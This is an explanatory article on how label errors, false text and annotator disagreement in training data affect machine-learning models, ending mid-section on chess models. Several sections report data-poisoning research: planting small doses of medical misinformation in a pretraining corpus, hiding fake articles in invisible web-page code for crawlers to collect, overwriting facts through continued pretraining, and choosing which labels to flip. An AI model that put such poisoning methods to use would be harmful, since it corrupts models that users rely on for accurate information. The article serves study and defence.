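# Errors, noise and disagreement in AI training data

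## How a model learns from data that contains mistakes

Machine-learning models learn from examples, some of which are wrong. A photograph of a tiger may be labeled "cheetah", or a web page may give the wrong year for a battle. Sometimes nobody has made a mistake, but two people disagree about whether a comment is offensive and the dataset keeps only one of their judgments.

Researchers disagree about how much errors in training data matter. Some want to find and remove them, while others expect most of them to do little harm to a large model trained on enough data. Still others keep disagreement in the data on purpose. People in this debate often confuse two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a model *tolerates* errors, meaning that it does well despite them. The other is that disagreement in the data makes a model more *robust*, meaning that the disagreement helps it stay accurate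 when labels are corrupted or inputs are unfamiliar.

### What training rewards

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples that shape its behaviour. Many also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer matches a stored answer or passes a check. Mistakes can enter at any stage, since a corpus can contain false sentences and an answer key can contain wrong entries. Image classifiers are simpler to train because they learn from one set of pictures, each with a label from a fixed list. Much of the older evidence comes from classifiers, because an experimenter can corrupt a known share of the labels and measure the damage.

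Pretraining, most fine-tuning and most classifier training measure a model's error with the cross-entropy loss. For each example, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the recorded answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. In pretraining, the recorded answer is the next token of the text, which may be a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss.

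Suppose the data contain 100 examples that the model cannot tell apart, and 70 of them say A while 30 say B. If the model puts probability $p$ on A, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at exactly $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that put 0.99 on A would pay 1.39, because the 30 dissenting examples become very expensive. The same holds for any number of answers. If answer $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the data, the average loss is $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, and the only way to minimise it is to set every $p_k$ equal to $q_k$. So a model that minimises cross-entropy reproduces the frequencies in its data, errors included.

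Those frequencies depend on context. If a false claim appears mostly in forum posts and the correction mostly in encyclopaedias, a model can learn to produce the false claim more often when continuing a forum post and the correction more often when continuing an encyclopaedia article, instead of reproducing the overall split in both.

Real models only approximate their training distribution, because a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining still leaves models roughly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often it is right (or, on questions that divide people, how people actually divide). This match gets worse over long outputs. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao (2025) measured how the word choices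 of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters become more spread out than those in human text as a passage grows longer. Larger scale corrects this drift only very slowly.

Reinforcement learning has a different optimum from cross-entropy training, which preserves a minority answer at its share of the data. If 60% of the stored answers to a batch of indistinguishable problems are A and 40% are B, a model that only maximises its reward for matching them should answer A every time. This kind of reward therefore tends to remove the minority answer, whether it is right or wrong.

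### Errors, falsehoods and disagreement

*Label noise* usually means training examples whose recorded answer is wrong. Its effect depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern. An annotator (a person who labels data) who is tired and clicks at random produces scattered errors, with no pattern for a model to learn. An annotator who has misread the instructions makes consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer to every item of the same sort, and a model can learn that pattern.

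False statements in text differ from wrong labels because the text is itself what the model learns to predict. A misprinted date on one page behaves like a scattered error, while a popular misconception repeated on thousands of pages behaves like a consistent one. But Kalai and colleagues showed that a well-trained base model (one that has been through pretraining only) would still produce falsehoods even if its training corpus contained no errors. Their standard example is birthdays, where no pattern connects the person to the date and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

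Annotators can also disagree honestly because no single answer is right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts the causes of bad annotations into five categories, based on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had run or done annotation. Only one category, called error, covers annotators who fail to follow their instructions. In the other four, the instructions are ambiguous, the item contains too little information (as with a blurred photograph), the answer depends on the annotator's own values, or the annotator is the wrong kind of respondent, such as an AI system filling in a survey of human preferences. More careful annotators would fix the errors but do little about the other problems.

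Most teams measure label quality by agreement between annotators, but Harvey and colleagues argue that agreement cannot settle whether a label is correct. Annotators who share a misreading agree with each other, so a high agreement score can conceal consistent errors. Trying to raise agreement can also discard information. One of their interviewees was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and the team could not agree whether a remark repeated through an interrupted exchange counted once or three times. They chose to code longer units of text, which they expected to raise agreement, but doing so lost the count of repetitions. The interviewee thought the repetitions mattered because a claim heard five times has more effect than one heard once.

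Cross-entropy loss treats annotator error and real disagreement alike. A 70/30 split between two answers trains the model to give the leading answer a probability of 0.7, whether the split comes from careless clicking or a divided public. That probability is correct if the public is divided, but too low if the annotators were careless, because the right figure is then close to 1. Many datasets lose the split altogether because they store only the majority label, the single answer that most annotators chose. A soft label would preserve it by recording the share of annotators who chose each answer.

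### A ten-class example

Suppose the training data for a ten-class classifier includes many pictures of horses, 60% of them mislabelled. Suppose also that the model cannot distinguish the mislabelled pictures from the others, and that it reproduces the label frequencies in this group.

| How the wrong labels fall | Probability of "horse" | Probability of the leading wrong answer | Model's top answer |
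| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over the other nine classes | 40% | 6.7% | horse |
| All on "deer" | 40% | 60% | deer |

The error rate is 60% in both rows. When the errors are spread out, the right answer is still six times as common as any wrong one, so a classifier that reports its top answer gets every horse right, but when the errors are concentrated it gets every horse wrong. The right answer remains the most common until errors reach 90% of the labels if they are scattered evenly, or 50% if they all name one class.

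In the scattered case, the model's top answer is right, but its confidence in that answer is far too low, at 40%. The model is also reliably right only when its top answer is used. Chatbots often *sample*, which means they draw an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a model that sampled from either row would name a wrong animal 60% of the time. Asking it several times and keeping the most common reply would give "horse" in the first row and "deer" in the second.

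### The price of random errors

With only two classes, there is only one possible wrong answer, so the limit falls to 50%. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much harder noise below that limit makes learning. Their running example is a customs official who must learn to spot smugglers on sight. During a training period, the official searches every traveller and records the result, then settles on a rule. Occasionally a search misses hidden goods, or an honest traveller is caught with contraband that someone else planted. In the model, each record is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, independently of the others.

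The official has a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. Consider a rule that is truly wrong about a fraction $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a record when the rule is wrong and the record right, which happens at rate $d(1-\eta)$, or when the rule is right and the record wrong, at rate $(1-d)\eta$. Together these make

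$$\eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and so disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the records. Every worse rule disagrees more often, in proportion to how bad it is. Random noise therefore leaves the ranking of the rules intact, a fact that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats as central to the subject. It does squeeze the rules closer together, by the factor $1-2\eta$, and telling apart two rates takes a number of examples that grows as the inverse square of the gap between them. Hence the classical result. To find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule with error below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

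$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples.

The noise term $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ is a little under 3 at $\eta = 0.2$, 25 at $\eta = 0.4$ and 100 at $\eta = 0.45$. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of being right about 80% of the time after the training period. With a thousand candidate rules, the formula gives about 580 inspections when noise is negligible and about 14,400 when 40% of the records are wrong. These numbers are sufficient, but tighter bounds exist. The official does not need to know the noise rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of it.

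So extra data can make up for the accuracy lost to random errors, though the amount needed rises from modest at low error rates to very large near one half. The guarantee depends on the errors being independent of the example, however, and Angluin and Laird themselves gave a small counterexample. It has two kinds of item, *a* and *b*, both of which belong to the positive class. Kind *a* makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time. Kind *b* makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The overall error rate is 49.2%, which is under one half. But the false rule "only *b* is positive" conflicts with 47.2% of the labels, compared with 49.2% for the true rule, so more data makes the learner more likely to choose the false rule.

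Deliberate errors can mislead a model at far lower rates than random errors can. Diochnos considers an attacker who can choose which labels to flip, and a learner that picks one label for each region of the data. The attacker selects regions that hold about 10% of the examples and flips just over half of their labels. This changes only slightly more than 5% of all labels, but the learner gets the whole 10% wrong. An attacker who can flip a label only when a coin toss allows it is much weaker, and in Diochnos's analysis the learner can withstand such an attacker at any rate below one half. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to damage unless one also knows whether wrong labels outnumber right ones in some part of the data that the model can distinguish.

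### Memorising the mistakes

A large neural network can tell one horse picture from another, contrary to the assumption so far. If each picture appears in the data with one label, the training loss is lowest when the network predicts every picture's recorded label with full confidence, even when that label is wrong.

Neural networks can memorize randomly assigned labels, which came as a surprise in the 2010s. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on it without changing their settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception architecture, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true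 labels scored 85.75% on new pictures. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor.

They also tried corrupting only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So the networks learned from the signal that remained, but memorising the noise made them less accurate.

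In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found good evidence that networks mostly don't memorise clean data, even if they can memorise anything. They trained a network for a single pass over the data from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if it first learns patterns that many examples share. With random labels or random inputs, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple common patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced memorisation of noise without hurting performance on real data.

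Arpit and colleagues found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained on noisy data had to be larger than those trained on clean data to reach their best accuracy on held-out digits. They suggested that spare capacity lets a network store the exceptions without interfering with what it learns from the other examples. They saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10, so the result is at most weak evidence that larger networks learn better from noisy data.

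Later work fits the idea that a network can memorise labels and still learn in the ordinary way. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on entirely random labels still learned useful visual features, provided training included data augmentation (altered copies of each picture, such as random crops). Only the last layers of these networks fitted the random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compares networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels. Their predictions match on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones, as expected when the labels contain no pattern to generalise from.

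None of this protects a model from consistent errors. Wrong answers that follow a rule form a common pattern, so there is no reason to expect a network to learn them last.

### How many labels are wrong

The test sets used to compare models are among the most carefully made datasets in the field, so their error rates give a conservative estimate of those in ordinary training data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of these test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, and five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items for the largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

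| Test set | Content | Estimated label errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
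| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues later had experts review a sample of ImageNet's unflagged pictures, and the experts rejected the labels of 16% of them. That puts ImageNet's total error rate closer to 20%.

A good part of that 20% is closer to honest disagreement, or to a list of classes that doesn't fit the pictures, than to plain error. Among the unflagged pictures, only 3.2% had a clear alternative label that the experts preferred, while 9.1% showed two things that could each reasonably be the answer. Of the 2,916 flagged pictures that crowd workers judged to be errors, the workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428, about half. For the others, they saw both candidate labels, or neither, or could not agree.

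The genuine mistakes were mostly systematic, and larger models reproduced more of them. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on only the mislabelled pictures that had a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when they scored the models against the original wrong labels and 29th when they used the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. None of the models had trained on these pictures, so they could not have memorised the wrong labels. The large networks had apparently learned the pattern of the mistakes and applied it to new pictures. However, the suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, which probably favours models of the same family, such as ResNet-18, and Northcutt and colleagues did not separate the effect of wrong training labels from other explanations. Over the whole test set, correcting the labels barely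 changed the rankings.

Newer language datasets can have higher error rates. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked four datasets in which each label records whether a piece of text is consistent with a source. Four language models relabelled 160 examples from each dataset, and two of the researchers, who did not see the original labels, judged every case where the models and the original label differed. They found wrong labels in 6.2% of the examples from PAWS (paraphrases), 8.1% from VitaminC (fact verification), 16.9% from MNBM (summaries) and 21.2% from BEGIN (dialogue). In one BEGIN example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, the text to check reads "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label marks it as inconsistent. With corrected labels, the measured performance of language models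 rose by up to 15%. The true error rates may be higher, because the procedure could not catch a wrong label if the four models made the same mistake.

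## The view that errors do lasting harm and should be removed

Researchers who want to clean training data argue that it is easier to keep an error out of a model than to remove it afterwards. Much of the work on noisy labels leaves the data alone and changes the training procedure, for example by giving suspect examples less weight. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) object in *Confident Learning* that this avoids the central question of which labels are wrong. The weights come from a model's own imperfect predictions, so the model's mistakes feed back into its training. Northcutt and his colleagues prefer to find the bad examples, delete them and train normally on the rest.

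Advocates of cleaning also distrust test scores. *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a lecture from an MIT course on data quality, describes an imaginary classifier whose training and test sets contain the same labelling mistake. It scores 100% on the test but about 67% in real use, and nobody can detect the gap until someone corrects the test labels. Errors also spread between datasets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong benchmark answers to labels that developers copied from older datasets without checking them.

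The case for removing errors from a language model's training data depends on how much false text it takes to harm the model and whether later training can undo the harm.

### Small doses of false text

In the best-known experiment, described in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical text in the Pile, a popular public corpus for pretraining. They wrote the text with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. According to TechSpot, they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

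The team then lowered the dose, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reported that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. But a model trained on the original corpus also gets some answers wrong, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the damage.

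The false articles made up only 0.001% of the corpus but a much larger share of its text about vaccines, which is the text that most affects what a model learns to write about them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers need nearly the same number of planted documents whatever the size of the corpus, so the number can matter more than the share.

Standard open-source benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Eric Oermann led the research. The team also showed that someone could hide fake articles in a web page's invisible code, where a crawler collecting training data might pick them up. The defence they are developing checks a model's output against a database of established biomedical relationships, rather than cleaning the training data. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

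*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used much larger doses and targeted facts that models had already learned. Developers often update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, and the researchers tested whether repeated falsehoods in that text could displace established facts. They paired each of 52 facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible wrong answer, such as a ball. They wrote up the claims in several styles, from forum posts to academic prose, and continued the pretraining of four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

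When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 21–28% of the time. At 50%, most models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or above the rate was 79–91%. Resistance did not rise consistently with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant, while the 7-billion-parameter model gave the most planted answers when the share of false examples was highest. Ambiguous answers became rarer as that share rose, which suggests that the models were learning the false claims instead of just becoming confused.

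At the two lower doses, the share of planted answers was higher than the share of false examples in the training data, even though the models had learned the right answers in pretraining. Some of these answers may be ordinary errors, since all four mixtures contained false text and there is no error rate from a clean mixture to compare with. The lowest dose was 10%, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of the small amounts of misinformation that a filter might miss.

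The wording of the prompt mattered too. In the hockey example, a model completing a sentence gave the false answer at a dose of 10%, but a model answering a direct question gave it only at 100%. A test using just the direct question would have missed the error at 90%.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

In most studies of planted falsehoods, researchers ask the model about the altered fact and score its answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether that answer predicts what the model does when a decision depends on the fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that gave certain countries a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false statement appeared 1,000 times. They trained matched control models on the same text with the true capitals.

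The decision is a guessing game in which a simple program has to pick the capital from eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Its only evidence is the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each city corresponds to a different pattern of answers, and any two patterns differ on four questions. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so it still picks the true capital if only one answer is wrong.

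In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. But in the game, their answers led the program to the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than the controls' answers did. The direct tests therefore overstated how often the false claim decided the outcome. They also missed some of the damage, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the program to a third city. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the program's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often.

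Facts that passed the direct test could still lead to wrong decisions, which is more worrying for anyone auditing a model. After 500 repetitions of each false statement, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases nevertheless accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick changed to the false capital. Tian and Rizoiu found only about three such changes between two truthfully trained models. The direct test records which capital scores higher, but not by how much. In the cases that passed, the average margin in favour of the truth had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

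Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage. Further training on text without the false statements did not help, and in one set of runs the false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, and the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But the program's accuracy with these models was only 10.8%, slightly worse than picking at random, compared with 88.4% with control models that had the same corrective training. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, though they rarely led the program to the false capital.

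This is striking evidence of lasting harm, but it comes from three runs of one model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements stood beside true ones, as they usually would in a web corpus, accuracy was 82.7% after correction, compared with 88.8% before. Corrective training also hurt Llama and Gemma models that had never seen the false statements, so some of the harm can come from the extra training itself. As further evidence of persistence, Tian and Rizoiu cite work by Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025), in which some effects of poisoned pretraining survived fine-tuning.

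Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, of whom only 24 faced charges of deliberately lighting fires. A Qwen3.5 model trained on the posts wrote 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of which asserted arson arrests. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

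Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for the number would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the phrase about arrests for arson. Of the responses from models trained on these passages, 58.3% still included the claim that there had been arrests for arson. Correcting only the number would therefore have left most of the problem in the data.

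Broad benchmarks revealed little here either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than before. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a control trained on true capitals, so nearly all of the drop came from the additional training itself.

### Confident learning

False claims in a web corpus are hard to find automatically. Wrong labels in a classifier's dataset are easier to find, because there is a fixed list of possible answers. The best-known method for finding them is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed and released as free software.

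1. Divide the dataset into four parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other three and use it to predict the labels of the part it has not seen. A network tested on its own training examples might simply repeat a wrong label that it had memorised.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class on examples that carry its label. If $n_j$ examples have the label $j$, and $p_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$ for example $x$, the threshold is

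$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable as the likely true class. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count how often each recorded label goes with each likely true class.

The thresholds correct for a classifier that is overconfident about some classes. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. A picture labelled "fox" counts as a likely dog if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.85, but not if it gives 0.7, even though "dog" is still the most probable class.

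MIT's lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* use an imaginary dataset of dogs, foxes and cows. The "likely dog" column below comes from the notes, and the other numbers were added to complete the example.

| Recorded label | Likely dog | Likely fox | Likely cow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| fox | 56 | 60 | 0 |
| cow | 32 | 12 | 80 |

The classifier's results match the labels of the 240 pictures on the diagonal. The other 160 are suspected errors, and the largest group is the 56 likely dogs labelled "fox". The default version of the method deletes all 160 and trains a new model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples. Other versions also account for pictures that reached no threshold. For example, if 232 pictures in the dataset are labelled "fox", twice the 116 counted in that row, these versions double the row's counts and estimate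 that 112 of the 232 are dogs. One version then deletes the 112 pictures labelled "fox" for which the classifier most strongly favours "dog".

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the classifier's probabilities are not too far off and examples of each class carry the correct label more often than any other. They also assume, as Angluin and Laird did, that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class. This assumption fails when annotators consistently mislabel one recognisable kind of picture. If most pictures of foals carry the label "deer", the classifier learns to call foals deer, and the method can then flag the few correct "horse" labels as errors, in which case cleaning would make the dataset worse.

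The method works well on artificial errors. When Northcutt and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard network classified 57–61% of new pictures correctly. Deleting the training pictures whose labels the method flagged raised this to about 87%. The method caught 84–91% of the wrong labels, but more than a fifth of the labels it flagged were correct.

The gains on real errors are less clear. People checked 500 flagged pictures from ImageNet's training set and found problems with 58% of them, including plain mistakes and pictures that fitted two classes. Removing flagged pictures, up to about a tenth of the training set, improved accuracy moderately. On a million Amazon reviews, cleaning raised the best accuracy of a simple classifier from 86.3% to about 90%, but the method deleted around a quarter of the reviews. The estimated error rate in this dataset is about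 4%, so most of the deleted reviews were probably hard to classify or unusual rather than mislabelled, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing errors.

### Using language models to check labels

Language models are now often better than confident learning at finding label errors. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model on each task and ranked unseen examples by loss, putting the labels with the lowest predicted probability first. People then checked the list from the top. On IMDB film reviews, 69% of the top-ranked labels were wrong, compared with 42% of those picked by confident learning.

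Chong and colleagues also found that the people who check labels make mistakes. Because some crowd workers had rushed or cheated, they repeated the human review behind the published error rates for the IMDB and Amazon test sets. With stricter vetting, confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541 of the 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews, which would lower the estimated error rate from 2.9% to about 2.2%. For Amazon, confirmed errors fell from 732 to 510 out of 1,000.

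Another of their experiments compared random errors with human ones. For the human errors, they replaced some correct labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final answer. A language model fine-tuned on data with 17.5% random errors still did well on clean test data, but human errors hurt it much more because they contained patterns that the model could learn. Human errors were also harder to detect, since many had a loss as low as that of correct labels. Automatic cleaning may therefore be most likely to miss the most damaging errors.

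More recent methods use large language models to judge the labels. In experiments by Nahum and colleagues, over two-thirds of the labels that the models flagged as wrong with more than 95% confidence were in fact wrong. Automatic handling of these labels improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. Since nearly a third of the flags may be mistaken, it is safer to use the models to choose which labels people should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) proposes such a system for datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. Its human reviewers found errors in about 42% of the examples they examined from each of two datasets, and the measured accuracy of leading models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points once the answers were corrected.

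*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's properties from many test-takers' results. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The method detects such items well, but deleting everything it flagged would remove honest disagreement along with the errors.

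### Errors that cleaning cannot prevent

The proof by Kalai and colleagues that a model makes mistakes even after pretraining on a clean corpus also shows which mistakes would remain.

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a true-or-false classifier if we count a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose this classifier gets a fraction $m$ of statements wrong on a test set that is half true and half false. They showed that the model's own output must then contain errors at a rate of roughly $2m$ or more, provided that the model is well calibrated and there are far more possible false statements than true ones. So if nothing in the data helps to separate true statements from false ones, a calibrated model will generate falsehoods.

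A model can only learn the birthdays that its corpus contains, and the number that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing. If we remove one birthday statement from the corpus at random, the chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday equals the share of birthday statements that are one-offs. A new question from the same source is much like the removed statement. So if 20% of the birthday statements are one-offs, about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The model can only guess at these, and it will nearly always be wrong.

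This is how Kalai and colleagues reach their figure of at least 20% errors. They use the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many others never appear, so the argument holds even if the model remembers every fact that appears once.

The full result includes some corrections. If $s$ is the share of one-off facts, $N$ the number of training statements and $E$ the number of possible wrong answers to each question, then with at least 99% probability

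$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With $s = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the minimum error rate is about 18%, less $\delta$.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but this would make $\delta$ large. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because text that mentions someone's birthday usually gives the date. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a mistake, so it would gain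 from answering only if it was more than 90% sure.

Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained on a corpus with false statements to make even more mistakes than their minimum, although later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions. But their argument also implies a drawback to removing errors. A filter that deletes a whole page because of one false claim also deletes the true facts on it. If the page was one of only two that gave someone's birthday, that birthday now appears only once in the corpus, and the minimum error rate goes up slightly. This kind of information loss is one reason other researchers prefer to filter lightly.

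## The view that large models absorb errors and little should be removed

Researchers who favor light filtering make two arguments. The first is that scattered errors largely cancel out in a big enough dataset. The second is that any filter discards useful text along with the bad, and a large model gains more from the useful text than it loses from the bad. The first argument is older and began with image classifiers.

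### Learning when most labels are wrong

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added growing numbers of randomly labelled ones. Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so a drop in accuracy could have come from the wrong labels or from having fewer correct ones.

A small convolutional network (a standard design for images) recognised 91% of new MNIST digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 10.9% of the labels were correct and about 9.9% named each wrong digit, and that one-point lead was enough for the network to learn from. A 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per correct one. With five random labels per correct one, the right class was among a network's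 top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Larger networks generally tolerated the noise better, and the simplest one tested on MNIST fell to about 40%.

In another test on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues biased the wrong labels towards particular digits instead of spreading them evenly. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, as the ten-class horse example would suggest.

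Networks need more data to tolerate more label noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to the factor of 21.5 given by Angluin and Laird's formula for random noise, in which the number of examples should grow as the square of the dilution. Going from ten random labels to fifty dilutes the correct ones by a further factor of 51/11, which squared is 21.5.

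Most of these experiments reused the same pictures with different labels, so a network could not memorise one wrong answer for each. A check on MNIST that used new pictures for the random labels gave almost identical results. Correct labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones, so Rolnick and colleagues did not conclude that labelling can be careless.

### Why random errors cancel

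At each training step, the program computes how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters (its gradient) and applies the average. Correct examples tend to push the parameters in similar directions, while randomly corrupted ones push in unrelated directions. The sum of $k$ gradients of equal length is $k$ times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about $\sqrt{k}$ times as long if they point in random directions.

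Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared the gradients of correct and corrupted examples in an untrained GPT-2, a small language model, after replacing half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52 for pairs of correct examples and almost exactly 0 for pairs that included a corrupted example. When they doubled the batch from four examples to eight, the combined gradient of the correct examples grew by 88%. That of the corrupted examples grew by 45%, close to the 41% (a factor of √2) expected for unrelated gradients.

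Larger batches should therefore help with noisy data, and Rolnick and colleagues found that they did. But averaging cannot cancel consistent errors. When Peng and Jin gave half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels, a classifier scored 85% if the errors were random, but only 41% if all the mislabeled pictures in a class got the same wrong label.

### Outperforming the people in the data

Averaging can also make a model better than any of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings and giving the models only the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500.

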